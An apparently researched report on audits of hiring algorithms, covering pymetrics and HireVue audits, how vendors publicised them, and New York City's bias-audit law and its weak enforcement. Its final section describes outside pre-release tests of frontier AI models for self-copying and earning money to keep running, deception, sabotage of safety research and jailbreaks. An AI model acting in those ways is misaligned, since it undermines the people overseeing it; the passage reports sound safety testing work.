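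To find out whether this mattered for fairness, the auditors filled the gaps in the bias group's data using each of the other methods and retested pymetrics's original model. The impact ratios barely changed. They also trained new models on data filled with each method. The model trained on data filled by a decision tree had a clearly better impact ratio at one strict cut-off, but it correctly identified only 68% of the client's good employees, against 75% for the original. The model trained on data filled by averaging several trees matched the original on fairness and identified slightly more good employees, 77%.

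The team concluded that filling gaps in the data with the median was a poor method but did no real damage to the fairness test. The evidence supports this conclusion for the model they examined. They warned that their comparison of methods might not carry over to other datasets.

The retest also provides the best published evidence of how a pymetrics model behaved at different cut-offs. The auditors expressed these as acceptance thresholds, where a higher number means fewer people get through. pymetrics promised to meet the four-fifths rule at 50 and 70, and the model passed "up to acceptance thresholds of 80". The auditors' graph continues to 90, on a scale that goes down to 0.75, but they did not say the model passed there. Their wording suggests that the ratio dropped below 0.8 somewhere above 80. They also described the results as stable only for thresholds below 90. A failure at 90 would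 not contradict anything pymetrics had promised, but it would matter to a very selective employer.

### How much the team took on trust

The auditors stated that they had assumed pymetrics was acting in good faith and that the documents, code and data they received were representative of what the company used. If pymetrics had prepared a sanitized set of notebooks for the audit, reading them closely would not have revealed it.

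As their one direct check, the auditors watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and deploy a model after they had finished their analysis, and they confirmed that the code and process matched what they had studied. This makes it much less likely that pymetrics had given them a specially prepared copy, because the company would have had to stage the demonstration too. However, they watched this for only one model, and the data scientist knew they were watching.

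The team also tried to keep its methods secret from pymetrics. It asked only general questions at the first meetings, and later requested technical help or more data without explaining why. According to the auditors, pymetrics knew only that the audit was happening, that it would cover the training and testing of models, and that it might involve synthetic data. But the work plan attached to Northeastern University's contract also described tests with training data that was "100% white men" or 90% white men. pymetrics also provided the virtual machine on which the team did all its work, so the secrecy depended partly on the company not looking at what the team did there.

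I don't think that leak matters much, because the code from completed projects already existed and advance warning could not change how it had worked for past clients.

The more important limit was that pymetrics controlled what material the auditors received. The work plan called for five sets of real candidate data and a check that the company was drawing its samples at random from its database. The published report describes the full data of only one project, and the auditors wrote that they could not audit the make-up of the bias group.

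### What "passed" meant

Wilson and colleagues were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed. Passing meant that pymetrics had a process for testing its models against a standard it had chosen, that the code carried out this process, and that the resulting models met the standard on the company's test data.

There is a good case for auditing such a narrow claim, because the team could check it in the code and a failure would have been hard to explain away. The auditors thought the work succeeded largely because pymetrics had already written down practices that an outsider could evaluate. The drawback is that the company chose what it would be judged on. The auditors acknowledged that relying on the four-fifths rule may put legal compliance ahead of things job seekers care about more, such as whether a test is equally accurate for every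 group.

Passing the audit was also little evidence of the models' quality. The model that the team studied most closely distinguished the client's successful employees from the comparison sample moderately well. Given one person from each group, it would score the employee higher about 72% of the time. This figure measures how well the model picked out people who resembled current staff, not how well it predicted job performance.

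Even the fairness result depended on the bias group resembling the people who would actually apply. The auditors worried that it might not, because it included only players who answered the demographic survey, and because all of them had come to pymetrics through earlier clients, whose applicants might differ from the next client's. In response to the first concern, pymetrics showed the team an internal study of about 40,000 people, which found that willingness to answer the survey was unrelated to race or sex. For the second, it supplied figures showing that its players came from 191 countries and that its models covered a wide range of occupations. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but a varied group of players can still be a poor match for the applicants to a particular job.

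The auditors were less concerned about the audit's main known weakness because pymetrics said that it retested every model each year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. But they had to take this remedy on trust because they had not audited the annual tests, although the work plan had included a walk-through of the review.

Later data suggest that the weakness was real. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even after correcting for the number of tests. These positions received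 about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

This does not prove that the 2020 audit was wrong. A model can pass on the bias group and fail on the applicants for a particular job. The later data include models from before and after the audit, and may include customised models and models that pymetrics later replaced. The exact rates are uncertain because most applicants had not reported their race. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The annual tests were meant to use the same kind of evidence, the results of real applicants for each job, so an audit that included those tests might have found such positions in 2020.

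## How the results were announced and disputed, 2021

Around the start of 2021, HireVue wrote on its blog that its science team had worked with four "independent auditors" on four audits, some of them still under way, and promised to share the results. Such a promise is most useful when a company makes it before knowing the results, because it keeps the company from publishing only the good ones. By then HireVue already had Landers's findings and probably ORCAA's. It published ORCAA's report in January and Landers's in April. In September, it cited the audit results it had already shared and named only those two audits.

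### The January announcement

In a press release on January 12, HireVue (2021) announced the results of the ORCAA audit and the removal of facial analysis from new assessments. Zuloaga published a blog post about both on the same day. The table compares the wording of the press release and blog post with ORCAA's.

| Subject | HireVue's wording | ORCAA's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The case audited | "a representative use case" | "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business |
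| The main finding | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | "The assessments work as advertised", in a report on pre-built tests for early-career hires |
| Coverage | names early-career hiring, without mentioning custom assessments | "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms"; excludes custom assessments |
| Fixes | HireVue and ORCAA will keep working to "enhance HireVue's offerings" | ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about what it had fixed |
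| Fairness work (blog post only) | "a continual improvement process" | true of "much" fairness work; clear legal standards are easier to audit |

HireVue made a small but important change when it quoted the main finding, replacing "The" with its own name in square brackets. ORCAA's report has "Pre-built Assessments" in its title, so its readers know which assessments the sentence is about. Quoted on its own with HireVue's name added, the sentence seemed to cover everything the company sold. Zuloaga quoted more of the finding but put "HireVue" inside the quotation marks without brackets, as if ORCAA had written it.

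HireVue may have been right that the case was representative, since it knew better than its auditor how many candidates took each product, though the defence that Zuloaga later sent to The Markup, as printed, included no figures. But the press release used "representative" in a sentence about what O'Neil and her team had audited, so a reader would naturally take it for the auditors' judgement. Maurer, writing for human-resources managers, soon repeated the description while also reporting that the audit was not comprehensive.

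HireVue said it had dropped facial analysis "proactively" and cited only its own research. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment, and that the benefit "wasn't enough to justify the concern it was causing". The press release correctly limited the change to new assessments but omitted the slower phase-out in older ones.

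### The agreement readers had to accept

ORCAA announced the audit on its own website the same day. The notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue for the report, and HireVue required them to accept a legal agreement before downloading it.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described the terms in a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler had to agree not to share the document in any way, so he discussed it without quoting it. HireVue could still fairly say that the report was public, since anyone who accepted the terms could read it, and within a week Kahn had described its findings on accents and short answers. But the terms favoured HireVue in any argument about what ORCAA had found, because HireVue could quote the report's most favourable sentence, while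 a critic who had accepted the terms could not safely quote the sentences that qualified it.

The agreement also made it harder to catch a critic's mistake. Engler wrote that the report made clear ORCAA had proposed "more holistic examinations" of HireVue's algorithms, but the report's eight pages contain no such proposal. Zuloaga told The Markup nearly the opposite, that HireVue was open to a broader audit and ORCAA wanted a single case. The report doesn't support that account either. O'Neil could have cleared this up, but she declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment. A nondisclosure agreement may be the reason, since The Markup noted that such agreements almost always cover audit reports, though O'Neil did not say so.

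The Northeastern team avoided this problem by posting its report on its own website, next to the contract. Readers could check any statement about the audit against the text, apart from the section removed at pymetrics's request. Fifteen months after HireVue's announcement, HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) quoted the statement in ORCAA's report that its audit was not comprehensive.

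### The April announcement

HireVue (2021) released the Landers audit on April 7 under the headline "Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments". HireVue opened the announcement by accurately quoting Landers's favourable overall conclusion, but ended the quotation just before he wrote that there was "room for improvement in HireVue's product line, as with all tests".

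A second quotation in HireVue's press release does not match the executive summary that the company posted. In the release, Landers found the company's job analysis to be "of very high quality and rigor", resulting in "trustworthy content-related validation evidence and subsequent hiring decisions". The summary has similar wording about quality and rigor, but in it Landers called only the validation evidence "trustworthy" and described the job analysis as a strong foundation for later decisions. Content-related evidence shows that a test covers what a job involves, but it could not establish that the hiring decisions were trustworthy, because it does not show that people who score well go on to do the job well. HireVue may have been quoting a longer version or an earlier draft, since it referred to a "full audit narrative", and there is no sign that it changed the wording deliberately.

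HireVue also said it had used the results to identify improvements, such as combining structured interviews, conversational AI and chatbots in one "elegant assessment". Landers did not recommend anything like this in the summary. He recommended, for example, that HireVue keep better track of evidence from clients and label which data it had used to develop a test and which to check it. The press release described a plan for new products but did not mention the missing reliability data or the low agreement between raters. The summary did include those criticisms, and HireVue deserves some credit for posting it.

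### Landers's research fellowship

On September 9, 2021, HireVue announced a research fellowship at the University of Minnesota for Landers, who held a named professorship there (HireVue, 2021). He would work mainly on improving game-based assessments and produce at least two scientific papers. HireVue intended to use the papers in developing its products and promised to make the results public. Parker said the audit had identified opportunities for research and called the fellowship a "logical extension" of that work. HireVue did not say how much the fellowship was worth.

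The arrangement made sense for both sides because Landers specialized in game-based assessment, and his audit had found some of its clearest gaps in HireVue's games. He had finished his report eleven months earlier, and the published record contains no sign that anyone discussed a fellowship during the audit.

The prospect of future work can affect an auditor's independence even if nobody has offered any. A company that pays for an audit might later fund research in the auditor's field, and a harsh report could rule that out. The auditor may never consciously think about this, and readers cannot tell whether it had any effect. The auditor also cannot disclose a fellowship that doesn't exist yet. Landers did disclose in his report that he regularly consulted for startups and sat on the advisory board of a large consulting firm.

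Later funding can also affect what happens after an audit. If new evidence calls the findings into question, the auditor is the obvious person to revisit them, but this is harder while the auditor is working with the company on its next product. The same issue arose with ORCAA, since HireVue's January press release said that the two companies would continue to collaborate. Agreeing before the audit to do no other paid work for the company for a fixed period would have removed most of the doubt in both cases.

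### How pymetrics used its audit

pymetrics had less freedom in announcing its results, because its contract allowed it to share the final report only whole and unedited. It could still talk about the audit. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli mentioned that pymetrics had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". That was broader than what the team had checked, which was whether pymetrics's models met the four-fifths rule on the company's own test data before release.

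The company also promoted auditing in general. In a 2021 press release about FAIRTEST, its framework for examining hiring tools, pymetrics called for more transparency across the industry and explained the impact ratio, the measure that the Northeastern team had agreed not to question. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests that a new car undergoes before anyone drives it. The comparison fits the 2020 audit quite well, including its main limitation, since the auditors examined a test that took place before a model was used on any real applicants.

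The two fullest public accounts of the audit have different authors. *Algorithm Audits*, the team's web page, describes the final report as "authored solely by the audit team", meaning Wilson, Mislove and two colleagues. pymetrics had planned to distribute this report to its clients. After the audit ended, the two sides agreed to write a paper as well, which they presented in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Four of its eight authors worked at pymetrics, including Polli and Kelly Trindel, whom the contract named as the company's scientific representative for the audit.

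In a footnote to the paper, Wilson and colleagues wrote that pymetrics staff contributed to the background, design and discussion, but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results". The main findings are the same in the report and the paper, but the description of the product differs. In the report, Wilson and colleagues wrote that pymetrics's service was "designed to filter out applicants" before the interview stage. In the paper, they wrote that it was "designed to surface the applicants with the greatest potential" and pass them on to interviews. Both descriptions are true of any screening test, but a vendor would prefer the second.

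The joint paper had the advantages of peer review and a general account of how pymetrics trained its models, which is missing from the public version of the report. But it also gave the company a share in interpreting its own audit, and it ends with advice on how to audit other companies. Publishing jointly damaged the auditors' reputation for independence almost immediately. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler praised the audit and its safeguards but described it as "done jointly by Pymetrics and independent researchers", although only the paper was joint work.

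### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the announcement more than to the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of Arthur, a company that sells software for monitoring algorithms, told The Markup that ORCAA's analysis was "very thoughtful". But she thought HireVue had turned it into marketing material and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". If customers learn that a company can present a limited audit as a general endorsement, they have less reason to trust thorough audits.

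Engler also made this complaint, accusing HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that ORCAA had cleared all its assessments. The comparison of the texts largely supports him on the quotation. But he overstated his case when he wrote at Brookings that ORCAA had noted that the audit "was not representative of HireVue's models". He omitted ORCAA's word "necessarily", which made a warning read as a finding.

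Other critics objected to the audits themselves. VentureBeat pointed out that ORCAA had analysed neither code nor training data. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There’s No Easy Fix* (2021) suggested that audits may miss some kinds of bias and may be unable to confirm that a tool picks the best candidates. The second concern applied equally to pymetrics, whose audit had also not examined validity. Polli told HR Brew that a validation study was under review for publication.

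Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditing organisation ForHumanity, went further and told HR Brew that neither company had undergone an audit, only "a consulting gig", because there were no independent standards or certified auditors and the findings went back to the company. ForHumanity offers a certification course for auditors, so Carrier had an interest in saying this. His description fits ORCAA's work reasonably well, since much of it was helping HireVue plan improvements. It fits the Northeastern audit less well, because that team tested a specific claim and could have reported that it was false.

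### How HireVue and ORCAA replied

HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had published the report and said in its press release that the audit covered one scenario. It had done both, but that doesn't explain why it left out ORCAA's main caveats. Parker rejected Engler's charge of mischaracterisation and told VentureBeat that he was proud of the outcome.

Zuloaga told HR Brew that ORCAA had requested several specific analyses of the data and models, and that HireVue's team had provided all of them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that HireVue hid something, but the company still ran the analyses itself.

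The best defence of HireVue is that it didn't have to do any of this. ORCAA wrote in its report that most companies never undertake an independent audit and that HireVue deserved credit for doing so. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would uncover a problem the company couldn't fix, and the company could then no longer plead ignorance. Engler acknowledged a similar risk. Amazon scrapped an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it was biased against women, but people mostly remember that Amazon built it. Kahn accepted that public relations may have been part of HireVue's motive, but thought the company seemed sincere and that others should follow its example.

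If critics treat a company that publishes a limited audit more harshly than one that publishes nothing, fewer companies will volunteer to publish audits. But HireVue could easily have avoided much of the criticism by including in its press release ORCAA's sentence saying that the audit was not comprehensive.

### Did the auditors' finances explain the difference?

Writing for Brookings, Engler compared the two audits and judged the Northeastern one much more thorough. He thought it relevant that the Northeastern auditors were academics with other income, while ORCAA was a company that depended on client fees. Each auditor had accepted money from the company it audited, so his argument was about how much each needed the money.

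Two cases can't establish this, because the audits differed in too many other ways. ORCAA wanted to discover how an assessment might fail the people it affected, which calls for interviews, while the Northeastern team wanted to check whether software did what its maker claimed, which calls for reading code. O'Neil's method would probably have been much the same if a foundation had paid. The budgets may have differed too, but neither ORCAA nor Landers gave a fee in the published report to compare with Northeastern's. The Northeastern team also had a professional reason to be thorough, since they could publish a new method at a leading conference.

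Landers's audit is a useful third case that Engler did not discuss. Landers had a university post and a record of public research funding, so he did not depend on HireVue for a living. Yet his audit, like ORCAA's, reviewed what the company told and showed him. He did the work through his private firm, so his position differed from that of Wilson's team, but his case still suggests that another income is not enough to make an audit deep.

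ORCAA's later business supports the same conclusion. Its website now offers the bias audits that New York City requires, in which an auditor must calculate impact ratios. The firm still depends on fees, but it sells a more quantitative audit where the law requires one. This fits another explanation Engler gave, that the lack of common standards accounted "in part" for the difference between the audits. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, likewise told VentureBeat that an algorithmic audit was whatever the chosen auditor happened to offer, and that the complaints about HireVue's announcement partly reflected the absence of legal requirements.

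Engler's broader argument about the market is stronger than his comparison of the two audits. He wrote that auditors' need to sell their services would ultimately decide which of them survived. This could happen even if no auditor ever softened a finding, because companies could keep hiring the auditors whose usual methods they found comfortable until the more demanding ones ran out of clients. Testing this would require data on many audits, including those that companies considered and turned down.

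Engler, Parker and Appel all wanted common standards for what an audit should cover. New York City was already considering a law that would require annual audits of hiring algorithms, but The Markup reported in February 2021 that the proposal did not specify how auditors should conduct them.

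## Mandatory bias audits in New York City, 2021 to 2026

In late 2021, New York's City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the first law anywhere to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. It specified what auditors must measure and required employers to publish the results, which addressed two of the main complaints about HireVue's audits. But the employer or the vendor still chose and paid the auditor. Employers also decided whether their software fell under the law, and most of those that researchers later checked had published no audit results.

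### What employers must calculate and publish

After two delays, the city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for jobs at a New York office unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement even if a vendor built the tool. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

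The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the audit requirement, set out the minimum contents of an audit in a list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The Northeastern team had left these combinations out of its 2020 audit of pymetrics. An auditor may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

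Some tools score candidates and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected, or about half the candidates, regardless of the cut-off the employer uses. Impact ratios usually fall as the cut-off rises, so the audit can understate disparities when employers interview only the top tenth.

The employer must post a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of candidates in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also state how many candidates the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Auditors may not guess the missing information, which rules out methods such as predicting race from video thumbnails, as HireVue's researchers once did.

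The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The council relied on publicity to make applicants avoid employers with bad results and to make employers press vendors for fairer products.

### Who counts as independent

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but because audits are required every year, every auditor still has a reason to want the client to return. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool.

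For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues studied how this worked in practice, inviting 42 people and interviewing 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Some thought they could both advise and audit a client, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The researchers also heard of employers that had another department of their own company do the audit, which the city's definition plainly rules out.

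Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors hired by employers often need data from the vendor, but the law does not require vendors to provide it. One interviewee described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others encountered nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their customers.

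The same interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city gave almost no guidance on choosing a sample. Nobody admitted to doing this, but auditors reported that colleagues or clients were filling gaps in demographic data in ways the rules forbid, for example by inferring race from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, since the national population is split roughly evenly.

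Interviews with sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any of this was, and several of the researchers had argued for stronger rules while the city was drafting them. But the interviewees made their living from this law, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

### HireVue hires DCI Consulting

HireVue (2023) announced in a press release on January 28, 2023, before the rules were final, that it had hired DCI Consulting Group, a Washington firm specialising in employment compliance, to audit its algorithms under the proposed version. DCI would check competency-based and game-based algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined, across several job levels and uses.

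This arrangement was better than the one with ORCAA in several respects. DCI covered more of HireVue's products and had to calculate figures that HireVue had not chosen. HireVue also made its promise to post the results when the audit had only just begun, whereas it already knew some of the results it promised to share in its blog post about four audits.

HireVue headlined its press release "Hirevue leads industry in fair and ethical hiring practice", though so far it had only hired an auditor. It called the move "proactive", which was fair in that the law placed no duty on vendors. But its customers in New York were about to need such audits, and HireVue told them in the release that DCI's work might help support their use of the product.

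*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the published audits, found that four HireVue customers (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) had posted reports with what appeared to be the same results for the vendor's tools. The researchers call these "silent duplicates" because the reports did not disclose the overlap. Every case they found was in an audit by DCI, and all but one concerned HireVue's tools.

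The city allows employers that use the same tool to pool their data, and each can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. The rules set no minimum contribution. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from a pooled audit how the tool has treated JetBlue's applicants. In 2020, Landers had recommended that HireVue study each customer's applicants separately, which a pooled audit does not do.

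### BABL AI audits pymetrics

Harver, the new owner of pymetrics, chose BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa City. The firm's report of July 17, 2025 covers the pymetrics games, which Harver now sells as its Soft Skills Platform, and uses data on people who completed them in 2024. The bank Standard Chartered has posted the report on its website with a short introduction for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment*. The vendor probably wrote the introduction, which names no author but refers to "our hiring tools".

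According to the introduction, the audit found compliance with the requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI's list of out-of-scope matters included certifying that the model is "bias-free".

The published ratios are good, all above 0.9, including those for combinations of race and sex. But by the audit's own counts, the ratios that involve race cover only about a third of the applicants.

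| Calculation | Applicants included | Share of all 474,711 | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 283,256 | 60% | 0.99 (women) |
| By race or ethnicity | 157,198 | 33% | 0.91 (Asian applicants) |
| By both combined | 143,534 | 30% | 0.92 (Hispanic men) |

BABL AI disclosed the number of missing applicants, as the law requires. The introduction reproduced the tables of results without that note.

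The tables do allow a partial check on the missing applicants. They imply that applicants who gave their sex but not their race passed about 53% of the time, compared with 55% for those who gave both. This small difference is mildly reassuring, but it cannot show whether pass rates differed between racial groups among the people who did not give their race.

The ratios also depend on the cut-off. BABL AI's report gives results only for the 50th percentile, where "Recommended" normally begins. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the lowest ratio in the racial comparison would drop from 0.91 to about 0.87 at the 70th percentile and 0.81 at the 90th. Both would still meet the four-fifths rule, so the tool's pass in the pooled results probably does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

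A more serious problem is that the audit pooled applicants for every client's models into one set of figures. Bommasani and colleagues found with earlier pymetrics data that a passing pooled ratio for Black applicants can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In the 2024 data, Black applicants had the highest pass rate of any group large enough to count, so their outcomes may have improved, but pooled results can't show that they improved for each job.

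BABL AI gave the platform an overall "PASS" in the 2025 audit. Harver did the bias testing itself. BABL AI then inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis to judge whether Harver's testing and risk management met a list of criteria. For the 2020 pass, by contrast, the Northeastern team had run pymetrics's code and checked whether its models met the four-fifths rule.

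One criterion requires the company to justify any impact ratio below 0.8 based on its possible sources, so a tool could break the four-fifths rule and still pass the audit. Another lets a company infer people's race or sex if it justifies the method, although the city forbids inferred data. Harver's data lists many people's race or sex as unknown, which suggests that it did not infer them.

BABL AI had to write its own criteria because the law supplied so few. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that the firm derived them from the text of the law and its own experience of testing algorithms. The firm went beyond the legal minimum by also examining who at Harver was responsible for bias and whether the company had assessed its risks. It also published the criteria, so anyone can see what a pass requires.

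A reader can't easily judge how hard the audit is to pass. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing mark in any part. According to the firm's description of its method, the auditor drafts the report once the company has met the criteria, and there is no step for publishing a failure. Clients may well fix problems during the audit, which would be good, but the public record would show only passes no matter how many companies had struggled or given up.

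### How many employers published an audit

To find out whether employers were complying, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job seeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on the website of each of 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had posted both.

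An employer with no audit on its website may still be complying with the law, so the researchers did not conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking it. An employer might not use such software, might have told applicants by email, or might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" its decisions. An employer needs an audit only if it gives the tool more weight than any other factor, so the same tool can require an audit at one employer and not at another. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption. The researchers named this "null compliance".

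Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Groves and colleagues' interviewees blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by vendors and large employers. In public comments on the draft rules, industry wanted to keep the "substantially assist" test, while civil society groups wanted to remove it.

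The published audits may not be typical. The Cornell study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The Cornell researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups and did not answer their questions.

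A company has good reason not to publish a bad audit result. Published ratios could become evidence in a discrimination suit, while the city's fine for withholding them is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a much larger collection of 44 reports containing 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on algorithmic discrimination, led the work, but the team published its data and code for others to check. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if even one is low, which helps reconcile this figure with the earlier result. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex, so the additional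 calculations were worth requiring.

The audits varied widely in quality. One auditor had no real scores and generated them with a random-number function, so its results did not measure the tool. In another audit, test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Missing information was the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To show how much it could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group and calculated the extremes:

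lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (known + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known women and 50 of 100 known men, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants were women, the true selection rate for women could be from 25% to 75%, and their impact ratio could be as low as 0.5. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledged that this assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

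### Enforcement

The city mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they have never heard of, and those who did try had trouble getting through. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

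The city had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which may have involved fewer than 17 companies. The violations included doubts about whether auditors were independent, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. City staff had not followed their own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

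Even this comparison probably understates the problem. The city took the 32 companies from Cornell and ACLU researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review left out companies that should have published one and never did.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, consult its own technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to look for violations proactively, to research why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The reforms should therefore do more to improve the city's checks on published audits than to address employers that publish none.

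### A complaint about a group the audits leave out

The law requires figures only for race and sex. BABL AI's report on pymetrics lists disability and age among the characteristics the analysis did not include, and HireVue announced DCI's audit as one of race and gender.

A complaint that the ACLU and others filed against Intuit and HireVue in March 2025 illustrates what this can miss. It concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman in Colorado who had worked for Intuit since 2019 and earned a bonus every year. When she applied for promotion to manager in 2024, Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue video interview. She requested human captioning because parts of the interview had no subtitles, and she alleges that Intuit did not provide it. Intuit rejected her and advised her to "practice active listening".

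The complaint also argues that HireVue's software probably scored D.K. unfairly. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Intuit had already seen a similar failure in its own software, which marked D.K. down for departing from a script because it could not process her accent. The complaint includes no transcript or score from the HireVue interview. It was sent to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, according to Public Justice's *Civil rights groups allege Intuit used HireVue's discriminatory AI hiring technology* (2025).

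HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also denied the allegations and said it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. If Friedman is right, no algorithm scored D.K., and the argument about speech recognition fails. The allegation about captions would remain, because it doesn't depend on how anyone scored her answers.

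New York's law would not have covered a job in Colorado, and its audits probably would not have caught either problem anyway. Adding disability to the required categories would not be enough, because many applicants do not disclose a disability and deaf applicants would often fall below the 2% threshold under which an auditor may leave a group out. An impact ratio also cannot show that a candidate was unable to follow the questions. ORCAA's 2020 interviews with groups representing candidates were better suited to finding this sort of failure, but the city's law does not require such interviews.

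## Outside tests of frontier models before release, 2023 to mid-2026

Developers of frontier AI models began inviting outsiders to test unreleased models in about 2023, while New York was still writing the rules for its bias audits. No law required these tests, and most of them measured dangerous capabilities rather than fairness. In March 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team tested whether either model could operate without human help, for example by copying itself to new computers and earning money to keep running, and concluded that neither could yet. The team later became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

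METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 14 evaluation reports from March 2023 to June 2026 and marks 11 as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test. METR has also tested some models after their release without involving the developer. But an outsider can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees.

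### The usual arrangement

The developer picks an evaluator, has it sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives it access to a nearly finished model, usually for days or weeks. The evaluator tests the model and reports the results to the developer, which summarises them in the model's system card. The developer publishes this document with the model, and most of it covers the developer's own tests. Some evaluators also publish a full report.

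OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, describes tests by several outside organisations. METR tested how well the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could work on its own, and Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested it for deception. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and attacked its safeguards. Four private firms, which OpenAI did not name, searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent).

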